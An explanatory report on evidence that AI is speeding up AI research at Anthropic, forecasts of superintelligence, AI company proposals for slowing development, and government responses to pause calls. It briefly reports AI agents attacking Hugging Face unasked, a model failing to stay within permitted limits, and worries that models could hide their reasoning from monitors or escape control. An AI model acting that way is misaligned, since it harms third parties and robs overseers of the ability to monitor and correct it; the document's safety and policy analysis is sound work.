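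The best outside evidence on that speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

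METR's staff interviewed about 15 people and examined Anthropic's internal test scores, training compute, headcount, its own analyses of the speed-up, and records of how much code and computing its AI agents accounted for. Mowshowitz quotes the full list in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews. Two Anthropic researchers collected data for METR and commented on the analysis. METR's judgments were independent, but almost all its raw material came from Anthropic.

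The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company had not released. METR fitted one trend to scores before October 2025 and another to scores since. The later trend was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The interval reflects only the statistical uncertainty in that one calculation. When METR varied its methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, close to its overall judgment of 1.3 to 3.

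According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had earlier estimated a speed-up of 1.7 in the documentation for a public model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR attributed its own higher figure to newer, unreleased models. People who had seen only the public models could reasonably have concluded that less had changed.

The estimated speed-up also depends on where the new trend is taken to start. When Anthropic analysed its scores up to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, starting the new trend at one model gave a speed-up of 1.86, and starting it at the next gave 4.28, though the second figure was based on very few scores. METR had more models and a full year of data, so its result is steadier, but a year is still a short time to measure a trend.

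80,000 Hours considers the philosopher Toby Ord's objection to the 1.9 figure the strongest. Ord pointed out that Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors. Such a run tends to bring a one-off jump, and a jump within the most recent year makes the trend look steeper than it is. Allowing for the jump, Ord gets about 1.4. METR is confident that growth in training compute did not speed up, but this doesn't fully answer Ord, because compute can grow steadily on average and still increase in large steps.

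METR itself got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, making the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its rivals do. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's figure using public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

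METR attributed perhaps 80% of the present speed-up to AI and called this a guess. The share matters because a speed-up from hiring or one lucky discovery would probably fade, while one from AI could be self-reinforcing.

Some of the reasoning is public. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the faster pace. It thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025, but 80,000 Hours reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could not explain why the faster pace had lasted. The new trend also starts at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours, which fits the explanation that AI is speeding up research. Researchers told METR that they now found promising directions by giving Claude many ideas at once and seeing which worked. They said AI was mostly assisting people rather than doing research alone, though METR saw signs that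 independent work would soon matter more.

The most dramatic figure deserves the least weight. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, staff with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express noted that this was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regarded these polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge such speed-ups accurately.

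The rest of the evidence is secret because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals, and it warned that readers would have to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Brinsa complains that the public received a verdict without the evidence. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

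His second reason is a serious one for anybody who wants AI to slow down, but it doesn't mean that nobody else should see the evidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Officials could read it without showing it to Anthropic's competitors.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic let it publish. He describes METR's claim correctly, but outsiders can't see the stronger evidence, and the public evidence is open to criticism. METR also said that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported disagreement within METR's team, although most of those who worked on the study accepted the doubling.

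Even a perfect measurement of this kind would cover only well-specified tasks, which a computer or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, reported METR's concern that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. The test scores could also understate progress. METR pointed out that scores in mathematics had hardly accelerated while AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

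METR's own tests of public models offer some evidence that Anthropic could not censor. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November that the abilities most useful for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. The difficulty of measurement is a problem for both sides, because a test that has become too easy for the best models can't show a slowdown or a further speed-up.

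### From a doubled pace to a date

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. Her *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) asks how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working for overall progress to double.

Models improve because developers use more training compute and find better algorithms. If growth in compute hasn't changed, algorithms must account for the whole speed-up. If algorithms used to account for half of all progress, they would have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. If they used to account for two thirds, two and a half times as fast would be enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

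Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so if researchers work k times as fast, algorithmic progress speeds up only by the square root of k. Making that progress two to three times as fast therefore requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast. Because the easy discoveries come first, keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work, and she estimates that researchers would need to work about ten times as fast, with wide uncertainty.

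This is close to the 12 times that staff reported, which Cotra found surprising. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because it depends on assuming that work and compute matter equally. If researchers' work had a third of the weight, the requirement would be the cube instead of the square, or eight to 27 times before allowing for harder discoveries. If progress has sped up by 1.4 times, as Ord thinks, the same reasoning with equal weights gives only about three times.

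Cotra's headline forecast is that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. 80,000 Hours describes a version in which two years of progress takes a year now, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. The steps from six months onward would all fit within 12 months, however many there were. In practice something would stop the compounding, such as a shortage of compute for experiments. METR found no bottleneck likely to halt progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and its view had changed several times during the study.

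Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures as the starting point for the AI Futures Project's update of 10 November. Four fifths of a 0.9-fold gain is about 0.7, and they estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They then estimated in several ways when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| What the method extends | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing which experiments to run, improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
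| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra research speed gained with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's existing model, keeping only the simulated futures that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late. Weighing them together, the group settled on 2027 as the likely year. Its forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

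The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they all rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data about itself, so one error could move them all in the same direction. The forecast date also depends on how fast the speed-up is assumed to have grown. When the group's model had to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November, its forecast moved later.

The forecasters' surprise is also a reason for caution. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November at under 4%. A result that unlikely may mean the model was wrong, or that METR's estimate is too high. The group mostly concluded that its model was wrong, but said it could not draw strong conclusions about why. It published quickly because it thought the matter was urgent, and warned that its work might contain errors.

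Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, also changed his mind, calling METR's study a big update towards superintelligence within one or two years. Hinton warned that Congress has "maybe a year" to act, but that estimate depends on how slowly laws take effect as well as on AI, and it isn't a separate measurement from METR's. Most of the alarmed statements that month weren't separate measurements either. Many people were responding to a single study, so the number of them is only weak evidence that the study was right.

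### The longer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, found much longer timelines in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. The definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

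The panel answered in April and May, before METR began its work at Anthropic. The institute itself has suggested that recent test results show that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. Still, panels like this include people who neither work at AI companies nor spend their days with people who do. They are less likely to revise a forecast by decades because of one study, which is a strength if the study is wrong.

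In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a "first general AI system". The second milestone requires a robot to assemble a model car, so it could arrive well after AI had taken over AI research. When Tegmark cited Metaculus in September 2023, its date for AGI was 2026. If he meant the weaker milestone, as seems likely, forecasters moved the date about two years later over the next three years.

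In September 2026, Gary Marcus rejected claims that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra amounted to AGI. He has long argued that such systems are unreliable in situations unlike their training data, a weakness that test scores can hide. Ramez Naam's data on real work raise a similar doubt about the tests. Both arguments apply to METR's result, which covers the kind of task where tests are easiest to write. They would matter even if AI were good at most research, because people would still set the pace if AI remained bad at the few parts that can't be skipped.

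The index has no natural unit, much as 15 extra points of IQ don't represent a fixed amount of extra intelligence, so doubling the number of points gained each year need not mean that useful ability is growing twice as fast. METR's interviews and redacted data were meant to make up for this, but only METR and Anthropic know how well they do.

Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures it examined, and the best fit was two straight lines, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. A new technique can therefore speed up progress for years without AI improving itself, and the faster rate can stay steady. If something similar happened in October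 2025, METR's doubling could be real without Cotra's compounding ever beginning.

### What could reconcile the two sides

Part of the disagreement comes from forecasting different milestones. An AI could take over research at an AI company in 2027 and still, in 2035, be worse than good professionals at some jobs that depend on tacit knowledge or long relationships. Lifland's group and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel could then both be roughly right. But progress would have to slow after AI took over the research, since an AI able to improve itself without limit would presumably master the remaining jobs soon.

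In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's study is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that automated research would then accelerate until it produced superintelligence. That acceleration depends on whether each round of self-improvement, even with no additional compute, improves AI enough to make the next round faster. If it doesn't, AI research would still be automated, but progress would settle at a higher, steady speed.

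Another part of the gap comes from timing, because the panel answered before anyone outside Anthropic had seen scores for its newest internal models, and most people judge AI by the models they can use. A new survey would show how much of the gap was due to old information. A similar study at OpenAI or Google would show whether Anthropic was unusual or had merely been catching up. One that measured unfinished, badly defined projects as well as tests would bear directly on the doubts of Naam and Marcus. Anthropic has promised its own analysis of its speed, but outsiders would learn much more from the evidence that METR had to leave out.

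People can decide about a pause before the two sides agree. Suppose a reader gives the AI Futures Project a one-in-four chance of being right, uses the middle of its range of probabilities for AI better than top experts before 2028, and thinks such AI is impossible by then if the project is wrong. That reader should still accept about a one-in-eight chance of such AI within 13 months. Marcus signed the 2023 letter even though he doubts that AGI is near.

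## Why do AI company heads ask for slower progress but reject a pause?

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both expect very capable AI soon, and in the autumn of 2026 both asked their own industry to slow down, but not to stop. Employees of AI companies had already published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Amodei linked to it in his essay of 12 September, where he wrote that pacing would not halt training. Instead, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026), Altman agreed the same day, and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right".

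On 30 November Amodei published a second part, with proposals for a law. Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out their own position in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

### Why slow down now?

Amodei thinks the pause the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He wrote that studying their alignment felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong, and believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

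Two things changed Amodei's mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Incidents of this kind led OpenAI to halt some of its work. Amodei worried that such agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

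His bacteria comparison works for laboratory research but not for the 2023 letter's other requests. Governments could have set up regulators, audits and the tracking of compute while models were still weak, and a pause might have given them a reason to start. Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that government action was at least a year behind the technology. He also wrote that Anthropic had not pressed for stronger rules in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the risks would take, so an early law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. The company instead backed laws requiring openness about safety testing.

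### Why not stop?

In November, Amodei gave three reasons for calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He said that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

All three are mainly reasons why a pause would be undesirable. In January he had argued that it was infeasible because, he wrote, the recipe for powerful AI was simple, authoritarian countries would keep going if democratic ones stopped, and nobody could enforce an agreement on them. He then thought even a substantial slowdown was untenable for the same reasons, but eight months later he was asking for a slowdown.

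He can defend the change by pointing to the American lead over Chinese models, which he says is rarely more than six to 12 months. A slowdown uses up some of that lead, but an open-ended pause could use up all of it. If the lead turned out to be longer, or if China agreed to stop too, a pause would be easier to accept, and only his other two reasons would count against it.

Mowshowitz finds the third reason the least supported, because Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build such AI safely or why the company would notice in time if it couldn't. The promise to stop depends on noticing in time, and Amodei did not name any test result that would trigger a stop.

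In early 2023, OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the company did not believe it "possible or desirable" for society to stop AGI development forever, because the potential gains were so large. This was an argument against a permanent ban, which the Future of Life Institute did not ask for that March. By November 2026, Altman and Brockman accepted that even a permanent ban could be right in some circumstances. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. They still thought it "imperative" to continue building smarter AI for medicine, science, business and national security.

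### A law that could stop a company

Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describe its five parts in detail:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a new frontier model when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
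2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
4. **A waiting period.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
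5. **Capability thresholds.** A qualified agency could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a set level of ability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, but he gave no values for the thresholds.

A government that used its powers under the second or fifth part would impose a moratorium on the company concerned. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reported that Amodei wanted the government to be able to temporarily halt advanced AI development. He rejects a general halt that begins now but accepts a halt that begins when a particular model fails a test, which is close to what Stuart Russell said the signatories of the 2025 statement on superintelligence wanted.

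The proposal goes further than the one he made in June. In June he wanted the government to be able to block the release of dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, but he didn't ask for power over training. He wrote that stronger measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon", if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than cars and aeroplanes. Power over training and internal use matters because a model that helps to build its successor can be dangerous before it is released.

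Mowshowitz supports most of the list but doubts that it would constrain a company that wanted to evade it. The big laboratories already test their models, so requiring tests changes little unless a bad result has consequences. He also thinks a company could satisfy a rule on risk reports without taking it seriously, and notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept another for its own use. The power to block a model would address these problems, but only if the regulator is willing to use it against a company worth a trillion dollars.

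### How the waiting period would work

The fourth part is the one aimed directly at recursive self-improvement. It would work as follows:

1. A company finishes training a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones.
2. For an initial 60 to 90 days, the company may not use that model to make future frontier models more capable. It may use it for safety work.
3. During that time researchers study the new model and look for signs that it is deceptive, hard to monitor or otherwise unsafe.
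4. A qualified agency may extend the wait substantially.
5. When the wait ends, the company may put the model to work on its successor. If the successor is also significantly more capable, a new wait begins.

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If each generation of AI needs help from the one before, a company could complete at most six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait, even if everything else took no time. Either wait would rule out the later steps of the runaway that 80,000 Hours described, in which two years of progress eventually takes only six weeks.

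Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would allow up to 26 generations of models a year. Amodei said that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting work on the next one immediately, and that the company may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated how much delay the trial would produce. He assumed that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop AI, and that all progress would cease during each wait. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. The wait that Amodei wants in law would add 360 to 540 days, which falls within the extra year or two that he said could make a big difference.

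But progress would continue during a wait, because the company could keep using its older models. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research. During a 60-day wait, the company would then do as much research as the new model would allow in 30 days, so it would lose only 30 days. Over six generations, the legal wait would delay progress by six to nine months, and Anthropic's trial would delay it by six weeks. With a larger jump between models, the company would lose more research time in each wait, so the rule would slow AI most when self-improvement was strongest. Extending the wait would also help, but that depends on an agency's judgment.

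The rule also needs to define "significantly" more capable. A company could avoid the waiting period by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant, or by disputing whether a model had finished training, since reinforcement learning on it never really stops. Outsiders could not see either kind of evasion, so the waiting period would be hard to enforce without the embedded evaluators in the third part.

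### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

Altman and Brockman want limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence can become. They think a perfectly aligned AI could still escape human control if people no longer understood it. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Companies would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

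In May 2023, two months after the open letter, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* made a similar suggestion, that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI could improve each year. OpenAI also thought that an international authority, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, would eventually have to inspect the most powerful projects. Neither the agreement nor the authority existed when Altman and Brockman wrote their essay three and a half years later.

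The new element is OpenAI's proposal to measure the limit using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text, alongside other tests. A perplexity of four means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Brockman and Altman call it the closest approximation they have to a model's IQ. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. Brockman says this is urgent because developers now check a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out, and advanced models may do more of their computing without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

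Perplexity is an awkward measure for an agreement between rivals. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare across labs and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from its own code. Altman and Brockman also didn't say what the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

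Amodei would give these decisions to public agencies, while OpenAI's essay leaves them to standards that the companies share. Amodei argues that self-regulation is not enough because one company that breaks the rules could endanger everyone. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, since laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. Some of that coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

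### What the companies stopped in 2026

Both companies halted some of their work that year, without waiting for a law or for each other.

| Company | When | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Late September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools | No fixed length; until OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards |
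| OpenAI | Reported on 28 September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic | November | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, until January |
| Anthropic | November | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve |
| Anthropic | Announced on 30 November | Use of each new frontier model to make later ones more capable | 14 days for each model |

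Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its permitted limits in internal tests. Amodei, by contrast, said that no incident or suspected incident had caused Anthropic's halt. The company also delayed full internal use of one frontier model, The Straits Times reported.

Anthropic also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News. It began requiring staff to train and run its most sensitive models on restricted groups of computers, and started reviewing its training data and reinforcement learning tasks. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. At OpenAI, Brockman said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during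 a security drive and assigned the engineers to protect its systems.

These transfers are better evidence of a change in priorities than the delay is. Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, and Lifland's group estimated that the delay in pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Moving more than 100 people off capabilities work might slow the company for longer, particularly if senior staff stay in their new jobs after January. The 18,000 repairs are hard to assess without knowing how many fixed serious problems.

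Meanwhile, competitors kept going. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count, and said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI had paused in September "at a real competitive cost", which they did not quantify, without knowing whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards.

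### Promises that came before

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules, once committed the company to stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. A new version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Under it, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, because a company that stopped alone would fall behind others that had made no such promise.

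That reasoning fits Amodei's case against a pause, but it weakens his other assurances. A company in a close race seldom has a significant lead, and Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The new policy therefore excuses Anthropic in exactly the conditions where the old pledge would have applied. Anthropic's November delay was a voluntary step that met a small part of what the pledge had required. Amodei described the company's new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

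A more recent promise has been kept better, but only partly. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. But Mowshowitz thinks neither company has given evaluators everything it promised, because both have valuable secrets to protect.

### Self-interest

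The two companies had a lot of money at stake when they asked for a slowdown. Both were preparing to sell shares in September, and each new capability can help justify the next round of investment, as Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* noted. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and some readers took Amodei's September essay for a marketing ploy, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

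Anthropic's share price partly fits this suspicion. The shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI. If investors had thought the delay would make the company lose its position, they would probably have sold. But the shares had fallen below their original price the week before, so some of the rise was a recovery. Investors also reacted to other parts of the essay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was using Claude to replace outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.

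A slowdown that applied to everyone would also suit the leading companies because it would keep them in front. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both a sincere company and a cynical one would want this, so the wording of the essays can't show which kind a company is. What a company gives up when nobody else has agreed to do the same is better evidence. OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's six weeks were both unilateral, but as far as outsiders can tell, neither company gave up much. Anthropic refused to adopt the 60-day wait unilaterally, which shows roughly how much it is willing to give up.

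### Too little, or too much power for the regulator

Häggström compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He had taken Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow to 50, but after reading the second part he changed this to 85. He thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its rivals do. Others dispute whether companies should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The writer Scott Alexander opposed this, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, replied in its favour.

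Amodei would reply that a company which stops alone loses its influence over the others. He calls his strategy a race to the top. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, rival companies adopt it, and he says this works best for the company in the lead. Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is a good example. There was no such example for the slowdown itself, although only a few days had passed since the second essay. Mowshowitz says the strategy also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

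Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects from the opposite direction, arguing that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects that regulating companies that can afford many lawyers will let them write the rules and keep newcomers out.

The part about officials is fair to the November essay but not to everything Amodei has written. In June he wanted the power to block models to cover only four named risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He hasn't explained how that protection would work, and the powers he now proposes are wider.

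The law would exempt small companies, but a newcomer would have to pay for audits, evaluators and risk reports just as it became a serious rival, and those costs would burden it more than OpenAI or Google. The waiting period, however, would help newcomers. It would most affect the company with the most capable new model, and competitors could use the 60 or 90 days to catch up.

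## How have governments answered calls for a pause?

No national government has paused frontier AI development. Officials who answered calls for a pause have mostly refused because a rival country would keep developing it, offered safety tests or disclosure rules instead, or left the matter to international summits that did not take it up. In 2026 a few American legislators wrote a pause into bills, but Congress has passed none of them.

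### 2023: tests and summits

The British government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023. The open letter calling for a pause was in the news the same day, so the paper was not a reply to it. Ministers wanted existing regulators to apply five broad principles, including safety and fairness. They planned no new regulator and, at first, no new law, which left nobody in Britain with the power to order a pause.

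Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT that same week for a different reason. On 31 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, saying that the company had no legal basis for training its models on people's personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it four weeks later after changing its privacy notices and adding an age check. The order did not restrict how powerful a model OpenAI could train, but it shows how quickly a regulator can act when it already has the legal power.

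On 17 April a dozen members of the European Parliament negotiating the EU's AI Act answered the letter. They agreed that powerful AI needed much more political attention but thought parts of the letter were alarmist. Instead of a pause, they promised rules for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. They also asked Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and President Joe Biden to call a global summit. The final AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the Commission can have a model withdrawn from the European market. But the Act mainly governs what companies sell, so it gives the EU little power over a model that a company uses only to build the next one.

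A US Senate Judiciary subcommittee discussed the pause on 16 May, when Altman testified. He said he didn't know what would follow a six-month pause, whether another pause or a set of rules. Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, said he agreed more with its spirit than with its exact wording. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said that scientists elsewhere and America's adversaries would not stop, and that he wanted safeguards rather than a flat halt. At the July hearing where Amodei warned about biological attacks, Blumenthal said the worst dangers might be only two years away. He took this as a reason to create a regulator quickly, but Congress did not create one.

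The White House responded with voluntary commitments and reporting requirements. In July 2023 seven companies agreed to test their models before release and share information about risks. In October Biden ordered developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, and to share the results of their safety tests. Owners of the largest computing clusters also had to report them to the government. The letter had called for this kind of tracking, but Biden did not propose a pause, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

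Britain hosted an AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the EU that acknowledged the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm but did not mention a pause. A week earlier the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had said he would not rush to regulate and asked how governments could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He told people not to lose sleep over the risk of extinction for now. The summit led to agreements on government testing of new models and to a scientific report chaired by Bengio.

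Sunak and the letter both described AI as poorly understood, but he concluded that governments should wait until they understood it before regulating it, while the letter argued that companies should wait before developing it further. Under Sunak's approach, officials would wait longest to regulate the dangers they understood least, and companies would keep working in the meantime.

### 2024 and 2025: from safety to competition

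The summits came closest to a pause in Seoul in May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to decide what level of risk it would consider intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it couldn't keep below that level. Any pause would depend on the company's own assessment, and governments set no penalty for breaking the promise. Anthropic, one of the 16, had a stronger pledge in its own safety rules but removed it in February 2026.

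At the Paris summit in February 2025, after Trump had returned to office, Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. About 60 countries, including China, signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain declined.

In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US government could pause AI if it became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, and that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. He had read AI 2027 and said the subject worried him, so his answer didn't depend on thinking the danger was distant. His objection applies to a pause by the United States alone and leaves open a joint pause with China.

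In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. Most of its 90 or so proposals would remove regulation, speed up the building of data centres or promote exports of American AI. Others would have the government test frontier models for dangers to national security, but none would delay a training run. The following month David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, wrote that people who feared AI had been wrong to expect a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself and leaves all others behind. He opposed heavy regulation partly because he did not believe predictions of short timelines.

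The only AI moratorium that came close to becoming law in 2025 would have paused regulation of AI rather than its development. In May the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have kept states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies in the race with China. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill without noticing the clause, later opposed the clause, saying that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

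Short timelines were a strong argument against the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. If powerful AI was three years away, the moratorium would have kept states from acting until seven years after it arrived. A pause in development gives lawmakers more time to pass safety laws, whereas the moratorium would have delayed those laws.

U.S. senators who wanted more oversight still preferred testing to a pause. In late 2024 a group led by Mitt Romney proposed the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office within the Department of Commerce. A 2025 bill from Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would have required developers to put advanced systems through federal evaluation before deploying them, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. Neither bill became law.

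### China's position

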